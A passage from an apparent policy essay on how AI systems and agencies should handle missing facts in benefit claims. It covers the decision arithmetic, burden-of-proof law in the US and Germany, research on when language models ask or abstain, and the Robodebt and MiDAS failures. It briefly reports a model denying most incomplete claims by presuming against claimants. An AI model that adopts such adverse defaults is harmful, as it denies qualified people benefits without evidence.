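So a presumption that is right 95 percent of the time can still be a bad one. The dollar figures are invented, and any price put on a lost month's rent is open to dispute. But the boundary between granting and asking depends only on the ratio between those figures. An agency has to judge whether one wrong payment is worse than 33 inquiries, which may be easier than putting a dollar figure on either.

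Treating all silent files alike is also wasteful. In the 1.0 percent case, presuming for all 960 silent files would cost about $20,000 in wrong payments, and asking about all of them would cost about $58,000. If 8 percent of claimants left because of an injury and 40 percent of those cannot work, as in the care worker's example, the agency could ask only the 54 injured claimants whose files are silent. Asking them would cost about $3,300, and fewer than four wrong payments among everyone else would bring the total to about $10,600.

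The risks of separate presumptions add up, so four independent ones that are each wrong 1 percent of the time would together exceed the 3 percent limit. If one $60 letter can cover all four points, sending it is cheaper than presuming.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models apply this reasoning to their own questions. The model estimates how much better its final choice would be after hearing the answer, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed level. That level has to change when the stakes do, because 90 percent confidence may be enough to guess an animal but too little to diagnose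 a disease.

### When the question doesn't settle the fact

A claimant may misunderstand a question, answer it untruthfully or not answer at all. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) analyze unreliable inquiries in medicine, where a doctor can withhold treatment, treat, or run a test first. They derive two thresholds for the probability of disease from the test's reliability and risks and from the benefits and risks of treatment. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests only between them.

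For the agency, let *h* be the share of failures that an inquiry stops, and *f* the share of qualified claimants whom it wrongly knocks out. Asking beats granting when

*p* > (*A* + *f* × *D*) / (*h* × *G* + *f* × *D*).

A perfect inquiry has an *h* of 1 and an *f* of 0, which gives 3 percent again. The table shows how far the boundary moves when one or two things change.

| Situation | Presuming beats asking below |
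|---|---|
| The inquiry always settles the fact | 3% |
| It stops only half of the failures | 6% |
| One claimant in ten doesn't reply, and the agency pays anyway | 3.3% |
| One in ten doesn't reply, and the agency denies the claim | 11.8% |
| The same, but a wrong denial costs $10,000 | 35.3% |

If asking prevents only half of the failures, the agency should assume rather than ask in the 5 percent case. The upper threshold also falls from 97 percent to about 65 percent, so asking is the best choice in fewer situations.

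The last three rows show that the rule for unanswered letters can matter more than the letter. If the agency denies claims for lack of a reply, a deferring default becomes a delayed adverse default for people who don't reply, and some who qualify lose their benefits because they moved house or didn't understand the form. If one in ten people don't reply under this rule, presuming becomes the better choice in all three earlier cases, including the 9.5 percent one.

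Paying people who don't reply avoids that harm, but then a claimant who knows that she cannot work would do best to ignore the letter. If everyone in her position did so, *h* would fall to zero and the question would be worthless. An agency could try to reach people by telephone before applying either rule, though this would raise *A*.

When the inquiry is reliable, a high cost of wrong denial does not change the 3 percent boundary between presuming and asking, but it makes denial without asking even harder to justify. At $10,000 per wrong denial, the chance of failure would have to exceed 99.4 percent to justify denying without asking. A high cost of wrong denial favors presuming over asking only to the extent that asking itself leads to wrong denials.

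Some questions aren't worth asking, even if the answers are accurate, because no answer would change the decision. National Academies Press gives the example of an exercise test for a patient who probably has heart disease. An abnormal result would put the probability at 98 percent and a normal one at 76 percent. If the doctor would treat at either figure, the result wouldn't affect treatment. Likewise, asking the care worker "Does your back still hurt?" would achieve little if the agency would pay her after either answer. Asking "What work could you do this week?" might change the decision.

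### Mistakes that somebody will correct

A wrong assumption also costs less if someone notices it soon. If a weekly report would stop a wrong payment after $400 instead of $2,000, assuming would be better than asking as long as the chance of being wrong was no more than 15 percent.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that compares the value of asking with the value of acting. In tests with ambiguous questions and a simulated user, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges overall when the user could correct a wrong answer afterward, because acting and being corrected was often as good as asking.

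The simulated user wanted the right answer and could recognize a wrong one. A wrongly paid claimant has no such reason to report the error, so an agency should lower *G* only if it has its own working check for errors.

### Who should do the arithmetic?

A model may not apply the rule correctly even if the system prompt states the costs. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told small open models to answer a question only if their chance of being right was above a stated threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

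The models might not have known how likely they were to be right, so Moon also gave them a proposed answer and the probability that it was correct. They then only had to compare that probability with the threshold, but they still barely responded to it. Frontier models do somewhat better. Moon cites an earlier test by Kalai and colleagues in which four of them abstained more as the threshold rose, though at high thresholds all four scored worse than if they had never answered. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also reports that models kept answering hard questions when the stated penalty for an error far outweighed the reward.

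Better models aren't necessarily better at choosing whether to answer or decline. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which they should have declined. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points depending on how serious the error is, and a needless refusal loses *C* points. Under this scoring, a model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). If an error loses 10 points, this threshold is 91 percent when needless refusals carry no penalty and 73 percent when they lose 2 points.

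GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75 percent of the answerable questions, compared with 62 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But it declined only 62 percent of the questions it should have declined, compared with 92 percent for Gemini, and its overall utility score was lower (0.73 against 0.82). Extended reasoning led all four models tested to answer more questions correctly but decline fewer of those they should have declined. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. UtilityBench uses other models to judge how serious an error would be, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

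An operator would do better to decide in advance, for each requirement, when the model should ask rather than assume, and give it an instruction such as "ask about ability to work if the file mentions an injury or illness". The operator should estimate the chance of failure from the agency's own sample of files that don't state the fact. Moon tried replacing the model's decision about whether to answer with an external cutoff on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The model answered less often as the cutoff rose, as it should, but a cutoff calibrated on one set of questions worked poorly on another.

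### What asking costs in Colorado

Choosing between assuming and asking requires an estimate of the time and effort that asking takes. The best evidence comes from Magesh and colleagues, who worked with Colorado's labor department. They watched adjudicators at work and found that fact-finding was one of the most tedious parts of the job. Many adjudicators kept their own banks of questions in spreadsheets, then pasted questions into the case system and edited them. The whole process can take weeks, depending largely on how quickly the claimant and employer respond.

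The researchers built a tool to speed up the drafting. One small language model suggested topics for follow-up, and another turned the topics the adjudicator chose into questions. The researchers then tested the tool in a randomized trial with eight adjudicators and 200 past claims. Each adjudicator handled about ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Four adjudicators were assigned to each claim, two with the tool and two without. The trial produced 788 drafts, and six quality reviewers and managers compared pairs without knowing who or what had written each draft.

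The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When adjudicators chose to ask, the average number of questions rose from 3.8 to 4.3. Reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool. All eight adjudicators still rated the tool useful, and half believed it saved them time. It sped up some claims that were already quick, but on complex claims, editing took up the time the first draft had saved.

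The reviewers did strongly prefer the assisted drafts of two adjudicators who had said the tool often found topics they would have missed. Their unassisted drafts had been weaker than their colleagues'. For staff like these, the tool would raise *h*, because a better question is more likely to bring out the fact that matters.

Working conditions also affect *h*. When reviewers compared the trial's unaided drafts with the questions the department had originally sent on the same claims, they preferred the trial drafts 56 percent of the time and the originals 26 percent. The trial's adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or more careful because they were in a study, and they faced no backlog. An agency that estimates the value of asking from careful trial work may overestimate what its letters achieve in a busy month.

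Even if a tool eliminated drafting time, claimants would still have to wait for replies, which probably harms them more. The $60 in the example would have to include the harm of that wait as well as staff time. It would also rise with the backlog, since time spent on one claim delays the next. Early in the pandemic, the share of unemployment benefits paid on time fell from 90 to 52 percent, and Afane and colleagues identify fact-finding as the bottleneck. If a backlog doubled the cost of asking to $120, the boundary would rise to 6 percent and the agency should presume in the 5 percent case.

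Asking earlier has the opposite effect. Magesh and colleagues suggest using a model to spot missing information while the claimant is still filling in the application. If an extra question at that point cost $5, assuming would be better only if the chance of failure were below 0.25 percent, so asking would be better even in the 1.0 percent case.

### What the 87 percent figure means

Adjudicators in the trial chose to seek more facts in 87 percent of claims, both with and without the tool. This is evidence against the worry that making questions easier to draft would lead staff to send needless ones. It also shows that experienced people, given time, rarely considered the initial claim and the employer's reply sufficient.

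The figure doesn't apply to all unemployment claims, because the trial covered only resignations. The researchers also selected claims partly by whether the department had originally sent a follow-up, so the sample may not match the usual mix of resignations. The figure also doesn't show how often the missing fact was ability to work, the default assumption in the Colorado prompt.

The trial's main limitation is that it used past claims, so no claimant received the new questions and nobody could observe how often a reply changed a decision. The researchers leave rounds of questions, time to a decision and appeal rates to future work. An agency could measure how often replies change decisions by having adjudicators record a provisional decision before they ask. Suppose they would have granted 870 claims but asked first. At $60 an inquiry and $2,000 a wrong grant, presuming would have been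 cheaper if the replies turned only 20 of those grants (2.3 percent) into denials. If the replies changed 200 (23 percent), asking would have been much cheaper.

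## What does administrative law presume when the file is silent?

For many facts, a legislature, regulator or court has already decided who must supply them, who must look for them and who loses if they remain unknown. An agency therefore can't choose between assuming a fact and asking for it on cost alone. An operator who writes a default into a system prompt adds to these rules and may contradict them.

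### What a presumption does

*A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) surveys several theories of presumption, including an influential one from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's "On Presumption" (1983). On her account, a presumption is a rule to proceed as if Q were true when P is true, unless or until there is enough reason to believe that Q is false. For example, if nobody has heard from a man for seven years (P), a court can presume that he is dead (Q) and let his family inherit without proof that he died.

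To *find* that a man is dead, a court needs evidence of his death, such as a body or a witness. To *presume* it, the court needs only evidence of the fact that triggers the presumption, and the judge doesn't have to believe the man is dead. Crummey's *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (2025) similarly describes presumptions in court as practical instructions on how to proceed until somebody meets a particular burden of evidence.

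Ullmann-Margalit recognizes three grounds for a rule that presumes Q from P. Q may usually be true when P is. Wrongly acting as if Q were true may do less harm than wrongly acting as if it were false, which is a common reason for presuming that a defendant is innocent. Or the decision-maker may be stuck, so any reasonable rule for moving on is better than none.

These grounds give uneven support to the Colorado prompt, which instructed models to presume that claimants could work. An agency can estimate whether the presumption is usually right and which error is worse. The need to move the claim forward is a weak reason here, because a model can also do that by answering "inconclusive" and asking a question. The prompt also doesn't require any fact P to be established first, so its presumption applies to every claimant whose file lacks a statement to the contrary.

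### Who has to prove the fact?

"Burden of proof" can mean the burden of *production*, which requires a party to present some evidence, or the burden of *persuasion*, which means that a party loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Courts and textbooks confused the two for more than a century, a history the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed at length in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). When a file contains nothing on a point, the party with the burden of production loses on that point.

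In unemployment insurance, that party can change from one requirement to the next. A California employer that fires someone must show misconduct to defeat the claim, according to CalChamber Alert's *‘Misconduct’ Not Automatic Cause for Denying Unemployment Benefits* (2025). The rule comes from *Unemployment Insurance Code section 1256* (Public.Law), which presumes that a worker was discharged for a reason other than misconduct, and did not quit without good cause, unless the employer gives the agency written notice of facts sufficient to overcome the presumption.

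Under California's statute, the agency must presume there was no misconduct if the employer never replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which denied 68 percent of the incomplete Colorado cases, would break this rule if it denied a California claim because the file didn't explain a dismissal. An operator in California should put the statutory presumption in the prompt.

Section 1253 of the same code, however, allows benefits for a week only if the agency's director finds that the claimant was able to work and available for work, and the claimant has to provide that information. If the care worker lived in California, the law would presume in her favor about why she resigned but not about whether she can work now. A single default in the prompt for all missing facts would be wrong for one of the two.

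### Who has to look for it?

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a question, but an agency may have to look for more evidence before applying it. For American unemployment claims, an appendix to the federal regulation *Quality Control in the Federal-State Unemployment Insurance System* (eCFR, 1987) requires the agency to take the initiative in finding information and to obtain enough facts before it decides. The agency may not pass responsibility for finding information to the claimant or the employer.

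The agency can stop investigating if the first information it gets shows no essential disagreement and gives a sufficient basis for a fair decision. Its investigation should not be so exhaustive that it unduly delays payment or costs too much. Under this standard, a model would not need to request information about every conceivable obstacle to work, but it could not presume a fact that is both doubtful and decisive.

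The appendix also requires facts instead of conclusions. In its example, "discharged for misconduct" is a conclusion, and that the worker destroyed the machine he was operating is a fact. The Colorado study treated any statement as established unless another statement contradicted it. An agency that copied this rule into a prompt would need an exception for conclusions, or an employer could defeat a claim by writing "misconduct" on a form the claimant never answered.

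Food assistance leaves less room for presumptions. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) explains that federal rules require an official to interview every applicant and, during the interview, verify the information and review documents that confirm residence and income. Even if a prompt told a model to presume a low income unless the file stated otherwise, the agency would still have to do the interview and checks.

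German administrative law is *inquisitorial*, meaning that the authority must establish the facts itself instead of only weighing what the parties present. Section 24 of the Administrative Procedure Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1976) requires the authority to investigate on its own initiative and to consider every circumstance that matters in the individual case, including those that favor the person concerned. The authority decides how far to investigate. Under section 25, it should also prompt people to make or correct statements they have obviously left out or got wrong by mistake or through ignorance, as can happen when claimants don't know which facts matter in law.

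In 2017 the German legislature added a sentence to section 24 that requires an authority using automatic equipment to issue decisions to consider relevant facts that a party has stated but the automated procedure would miss. If the care worker wrote about her back in a comment box that the program couldn't read, the authority would still have to consider the comment. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, describe the addition as a warning that automation must not hinder people's participation in their own cases.

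The sentence on automation covers facts that somebody has stated. Unstated facts fall under the general duty to investigate, which applies whether or not the decision is automated. Section 24 of Bavaria's *BayVwVfG* (Gesetze Bayern) lacks the sentence on automation but contains the same general duty.

### Presumptions that the law creates

In 1969, Judith Java and Carroll Hudson lost their jobs and claimed unemployment benefits in California. The agency interviewed them, found both eligible and began to pay. Their former employers appealed, and state law automatically stopped the payments until a referee decided the appeal, which usually took six or seven weeks. Federal law requires states to pay benefits "when due". In *California Department of Human Resources Development v. Java* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously interpreted this to mean as early as is feasible once the worker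 and the employer have had a chance to be heard. California therefore had to keep paying during an employer's appeal.

The ruling allows some wrong payments, and Java herself turned out to be ineligible, but it depends on a proper first decision. The Court described the interview as the critical point in the procedure and quoted the agency's manual, which required staff to seek the necessary information whenever what they had was not clearly adequate. Appeals corrected few mistaken approvals. In 1968, California made 441,927 decisions in favor of claimants, while referees ruled for employers in 2,602 appeals, about 0.6 percent as many. An employer's appeal is therefore unlikely to reveal a wrong presumption in the first decision.

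Federal officials later built a presumption on the *Java* ruling. Suppose the care worker has been receiving benefits since April and reports in June that her back is worse. The state may hold back payment while it investigates, but it has to decide by the end of the week after the one in which it detected the problem. If it misses that date, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 04-01* (2000) requires it to pay her immediately under a "presumption of continuing eligibility", unless the facts establish that she is ineligible. The Department still lists this guidance as active.

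Here P is the earlier decision that she was eligible. The Department bars states from using the presumption on an initial claim, where no such decision exists. States also can't use it in place of a decision, which they must still make as soon as they can. The Department acknowledges that some overpayments are inevitable, and the state must warn her that she may have to repay money.

| | Continuing eligibility | The Colorado prompt |
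|---|---|---|
| Basis | An earlier decision that the claimant is eligible | None required |
| When it applies | The state has missed its deadline | The file does not mention the requirement |
| What defeats it | Facts that clearly establish ineligibility | An explicit statement to the contrary |
| What follows | Payment, then a decision on the open question | A proposed decision, which staff may or may not check |
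| Warning to the claimant | Required | Not part of the prompt |

Both exceptions are narrow, and a bad back alone would not trigger either. The federal exception can be narrow because the presumption lasts only until the state finishes its investigation. The presumption applies despite known doubt because the claimant would otherwise suffer for the state's delay, but it gives no reason to think that her back has healed.

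American law gives veterans more help. A veteran who served in Vietnam during the war and develops disabling type 2 diabetes doesn't have to prove that military service caused it, because section 1116 of title 38 of the US Code presumes the connection. Section 5107 also gives veterans the benefit of the doubt when the evidence for and against them is roughly balanced, but it doesn't excuse the Department of Veterans Affairs from gathering evidence.

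The UN refugee agency's handbook gives asylum seekers the benefit of the doubt for another reason: people who flee often cannot bring documents. It advises examiners to do this only after obtaining and checking all available evidence and being satisfied that the applicant is generally credible. A prompt that told a model to give applicants "the benefit of the doubt" on an unexamined file would omit these conditions.

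### Can a developer add a presumption by prompt?

None of these rules mentions system prompts, so we can answer only by analogy. A presumption in a prompt could be ordinary working guidance, like a line in an office manual, or it could change the burden of proof, which usually requires legal authority.

There is a good case that a default assumption in a system prompt is guidance. Agencies have to tell staff which points to pursue, and both the American standard and section 24 leave them some choice about how far to investigate. Ho and colleagues cite 3,600 separate requirements for assessing unemployment eligibility, so no official could investigate all of them for every claimant. An experienced adjudicator who doesn't ask a laid-off accountant about her health is already presuming that she is well enough to work. Writing that presumption down at least lets a supervisor or a court examine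 it.

The *Greenwich Collieries* case is the best evidence for the other side. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, claimed disability benefits. The judge found the evidence evenly balanced on whether he had black lung disease and whether it had totally disabled him. The judge decided both points for Ondecko under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, which resolved ties in the claimant's favor. The judge also relied on a published regulation that presumed mining had caused the disease in miners who had it and had worked in the mines for at least ten years.

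The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the true doubt rule. The federal Administrative Procedure Act places the burden of proof on the party seeking an order, "except as otherwise provided by statute", and the Court held that this meant the burden of persuasion. A claimant therefore loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, and the Department could not change that by itself. The Court left the published presumptions in place. It noted that Congress had created some of them because such claims are hard to prove, and that the Department had added others by regulation.

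A presumption that the care worker can work would go further than the true doubt rule, because she would win the point without any evidence. Ondecko had at least produced as much evidence as his opponents.

The comparison is limited because state unemployment agencies follow their own procedural laws, while the Act governs federal agencies. Three justices also dissented, arguing that Congress had meant only the burden of production. They pointed out that the Department had applied its rule to one of the two benefit programs for more than 50 years. The decision still shows that a long-standing practice, adopted out of sympathy for claimants, can be unlawful if it changes who wins when the evidence is inadequate.

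The better answer depends on whether anyone checks the presumed fact before the agency decides. If staff confirm every claimant's wages before issuing a decision, a prompt that presumes sufficient wages only changes the order of the work. If the agency relies on the presumption to decide, it has treated a requirement as met without finding that it was, and it needs a law that permits this. The same sentence in a prompt could therefore be lawful in one agency and unlawful in another. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a similar uncertainty in Germany, where an authority's internal rules limiting its own discretion are a borderline case for full automation.

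A presumption copied from the law is easier to defend, as long as the prompt also includes the law's conditions. For example, the instruction "Presume that the claimant remains eligible" would misstate the federal guidance unless the prompt limited it to people whom the state had already found eligible and who were waiting for an overdue decision.

Adverse defaults are the hardest to justify. A 1945 Senate committee report, quoted in *Greenwich Collieries*, says that agencies may require applicants to make an initial showing but are not otherwise entitled to presume that anybody's conduct is unlawful or improper. If a model assumes misconduct because the file doesn't explain a dismissal, the claimant must disprove on appeal an accusation made without evidence. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which courts and a royal commission found unlawful, put welfare recipients in a comparable position.

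A presumption that favors the claimant can also create legal problems. The Labor Department interprets "when due" to require accuracy as well as speed, so that states avoid paying unemployment benefits that are not due. Employers largely fund these benefits, and their contributions can rise when former employees receive them.

Who writes the presumption also matters. Federal rules require *merit staff*, civil servants hired and protected under a merit system, to make benefits decisions, but other rules push agencies to buy their technology from contractors. Ho and colleagues conclude that states cannot tell where the boundary between the two roles lies. One agency claimed that its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules" and cleared a huge backlog in a month. If the system had also learned to presume certain facts, no official would have chosen those presumptions. An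 agency can avoid part of this problem by having its own legal staff approve each default in a prompt, including any a vendor proposes.

Weak enforcement leaves much of the responsibility with the agency. A state that performs badly usually only has to submit a corrective action plan, and states submitted 874 such plans in 2022. The federal government can impose a stronger sanction by withholding all administrative funding, but it appears never to have done so.

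### Notice, reasons and the chance to respond

The federal standard requires the agency to keep a written record of the facts it considered and to send the claimant written notice of any decision that adversely affects her rights. The notice must give her enough information to understand the decision, the reasons for it and how to appeal. "You are not able to work" would be a poor reason if the model had merely found nothing about her health, because she would not know that adding a sentence about desk work might have changed the result.

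If the agency approves a claim on a presumption, the claimant gets a notice of the payment amount, but the rule on adverse decisions doesn't apply. She may not learn that the agency assumed she could work until it asks for the money back. The warning that states must give under the presumption of continuing eligibility would prevent this, and an agency could use similar wording for a presumption in a prompt.

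An applicant must be able to answer evidence against her. If information from another source differs in an essential way from hers, the agency must tell her and let her supply further facts. If the agency demands particular evidence, such as a doctor's letter, it must give her a reasonable opportunity to get it. A default that defers the decision, then denies the application after a few days without a reply, could break this rule.

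Federal auditors could notice when a presumption has replaced fact-finding. According to Ho and colleagues, the auditors review 60 to 100 of each state's decisions every quarter and deduct points for inadequate fact-finding, mistakes of law or insufficient reasons. A decision needs at least 95 points out of 100 to pass, and 75 percent of a state's decisions must pass. States met that target only 52 percent of the time between 2010 and 2019, before generative AI was available. A decision written by a model could cite the law correctly and still lose points because no facts were collected about ability to work.

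Food assistance has less balanced incentives. The federal government makes states with high rates of payment error share the cost, but does not penalize them for high rates of improper denials. In 2023, 45 percent of denials were wrong or procedurally flawed, up from 34 percent in 2019. An agency that considered only the penalties would have a reason to presume missing facts against the applicant.

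### When does a draft become an automated decision?

Legal protections can be stronger when a machine makes the whole decision. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found only a few practical examples so far, such as notices of broadcasting fees and vehicle registration.

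Germany's separate procedural code for social benefits permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. A missing fact seems to be such a reason if the claim depends on it. Under German tax law, a case leaves the automated process when a risk-management program flags it, an official selects it for a random check, or the taxpayer asks for human review in a special section of the return. The social code doesn't list such triggers, so a benefit agency would have to design its own.

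German law places few restrictions on software that only prepares a decision for an official. Yet people tend to trust such recommendations too much, and the official's signature may add little scrutiny. The European Court of Justice considered this problem in a case about Schufa, a German company that sells credit scores. It held that a score counts as an automated individual decision if it largely determines a bank's refusal of credit. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits such decisions, with some exceptions.

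The score and the credit decision in that case came from the private sector, but a benefit claimant could make the same argument if officials signed nearly every denial that a model drafted. She might struggle to prove it, because, as one commentator cited by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warns, it is harder to show how much a machine influenced a decision than whether a human took part at all.

Since 1976, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities omit a hearing, and in some circumstances written reasons, when they issue decisions with the help of automatic equipment. Legal scholars now regard these exceptions as outdated, partly because reasons help people understand decisions made by opaque systems. Bavaria's 2022 digital law instead requires authorities that fully automate a procedure to offer advice, information and hearings by non-digital means, and to check regularly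 that the algorithms are appropriate and objective.

Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies already have a duty to evaluate AI systems before relying on them. They base this on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case under which the process a person is due depends partly on the risk of wrongly depriving them of a benefit and on how much another safeguard would reduce that risk. An agency that has never measured its error rate cannot estimate either. For a presumption about ability to work, it would need to know how many claimants with silent files cannot work and how many of those it would identify by asking. The argument is a proposal for how courts should apply the case, and it would cover defaults written by a vendor or by the agency.

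## What happened when agencies automated such assumptions before?

Benefit agencies used computers to fill gaps in files long before language models could read them. These older systems applied the same fixed rules to every file, and some handled so many people that auditors, courts and official inquiries later examined the results. Four programs left a useful record. Robodebt recovered supposed welfare overpayments in Australia, and MiDAS looked for fraud in Michigan's unemployment claims. American unemployment aid during the pandemic at first paid people on their own word. Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes, used two defaults side by side when states rechecked everyone's eligibility after the pandemic.

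| Program | Missing fact | Assumption | Who loses if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Earnings in each fortnight | The year's income came in evenly | Welfare recipients |
| MiDAS | Earnings in each week, and whether a claimant lied on purpose | Wages came in evenly over the quarter, and no reply meant fraud | Claimants |
| Pandemic unemployment aid | Whether the applicant had really lost work | The applicant's statement was true | Taxpayers, and claimants later told to repay |
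| Medicaid renewal from existing data | Current circumstances | The records on hand were good enough | Taxpayers |
| Medicaid renewal by form | Current circumstances | No reply ended coverage | Enrollees |

### Robodebt spread a year's pay evenly

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the government looked for overpayments using annual income figures. Officials divided the annual figure evenly across fortnights, a method called income averaging. Anyone who disagreed with the result had to prove what they had really earned.

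Suppose a student earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, or A$19,500 in all. She then stops work, claims benefit for the other half and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging that total over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$750 each, so she appears to have hidden income the whole time she was on benefit.

Her annual income was a stated fact, but it didn't establish what she earned in any particular fortnight. Dividing it made an assumed fortnightly income look like a calculated one. Assuming even earnings works for people with steady full-time jobs, but they seldom need welfare. Peter Whiteford, who reported to the royal commission on the method, notes in Austaxpolicy that it was especially unlikely to suit students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

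Averaging could also err in a recipient's favor. If someone earned more while on benefit than during the rest of the year, the average understated their income for the time they were on benefit. Because the scheme existed to find debts, recipients got no letters about these errors and had nothing to dispute.

The Department of Human Services developed the robodebt scheme as a budget measure that covered payments back to 2010–11. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is at most about A$4,300 a person on average. Field, in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, gives a similar number, but of debts instead of people, and says the government has since scrapped or repaid most of them.

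The flaw was known while the scheme was running. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging and inquiries by several oversight bodies. A person who won at the tribunal could have her own debt cancelled, but the department kept using the same formula for everyone else.

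The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, set up in August 2022, found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In a government statement titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quotes the commission's finding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

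The commissioner objected to averaging "without other evidence", as she wrote in her preface (reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). An averaged figure that disagrees with a person's reports can be a good reason to ask the person about those reports, but Robodebt used it as proof of a debt.

### MiDAS turned discrepancies into fraud

Michigan made the same assumption about wages and added one about intent. Its $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began operating in 2013. When a claimant's records showed a discrepancy, MiDAS sent a questionnaire, and a claimant who didn't answer could be found to have committed fraud. Fraud normally requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is weak evidence of it, since the person may have moved or stopped reading the agency's messages after finding a job.

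The wage assumption averaged earnings over quarters instead of years. If a claimant earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, averaging attributed $400 in earnings to every week, including the nine for which she had truthfully reported none.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, this process produced roughly 50,000 fraud cases involving about 40,000 people, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Some claimants lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered, and Afane and colleagues report that at least one person took her own life after the agency assessed $50,000 in penalties.

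The state reviewed cases that the computer had decided by itself and found 93 percent of them wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). Staff had some involvement in about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of those and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 percent.

Findings that involved staff therefore had a much lower error rate, though the cases that reached staff may have been stronger to begin with. Staff involvement was still a poor safeguard, since nearly half of these findings were not upheld on review.

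The agency's reasons for the 6,872 reversals show what had been missing.

| Reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeals body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Some findings were reversed because weekly wage records were missing, not because the agency had established innocence. After the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging, reviewers overturned these findings unless the employer supplied wages week by week, which employers were often reluctant to do. The review had in effect replaced a default against the claimant with one in the claimant's favor. An unknown number of the people it cleared may have worked while claiming benefits.

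In more than a fifth of the reversals, the facts that changed the outcome reached the agency only after it had decided. Appeals did little to bring those facts in sooner. In April 2016, the state auditor found that the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that local journalists had been covering the system's false accusations for about a year before that audit.

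The Detroit Free Press later obtained records showing that MiDAS also had a problem importing data. As a result, it often lacked information it needed for a fraud finding, but it made the finding anyway (Government Technology, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*). The computer's file could therefore lack a fact that the state already had, as also happened in trials of Nevada's AI tool.

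The agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer in August 2015. In 2017 the state agreed to broad reforms, and it later hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million, according to Bridge Michigan. The agency owed refunds in only 13 percent of the reversed cases; in many of the others, it had never collected the penalty. By May 2017 it had paid $722,093 in refunds, averaging about $800 each.

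### The same agency, with the opposite assumption

In 2020 the federal government extended unemployment aid to many people who could not normally claim it, including the self-employed. Adjudicators checking these claims often had no employer to ask. At first, applicants could certify for themselves that they had lost work because of the pandemic, which let agencies skip the fact-finding that was delaying other claims.

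The deciding fact was therefore stated, and the agency presumed it was true, as the Colorado study did with uncontradicted statements. But a self-employed painter who says his customers stopped calling has nobody to contradict him, unlike a worker who claims to have been laid off, whose employer can dispute the claim.

Self-certification got money out quickly but let through large overpayments and fraud, which left agencies with many cases to investigate. In Michigan, lawmakers from both parties had urged the state's unemployment agency to rush payments to people in need, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023). A state audit found that the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022, or about one investigation for every five of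 the state's roughly ten million residents.

The agency had paid nothing in nearly 80 percent of about 800,000 investigations still open, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, which reported the audit. Those cases could be frauds that the agency had stopped or genuine claims still awaiting payment, and the total does not separate the two.

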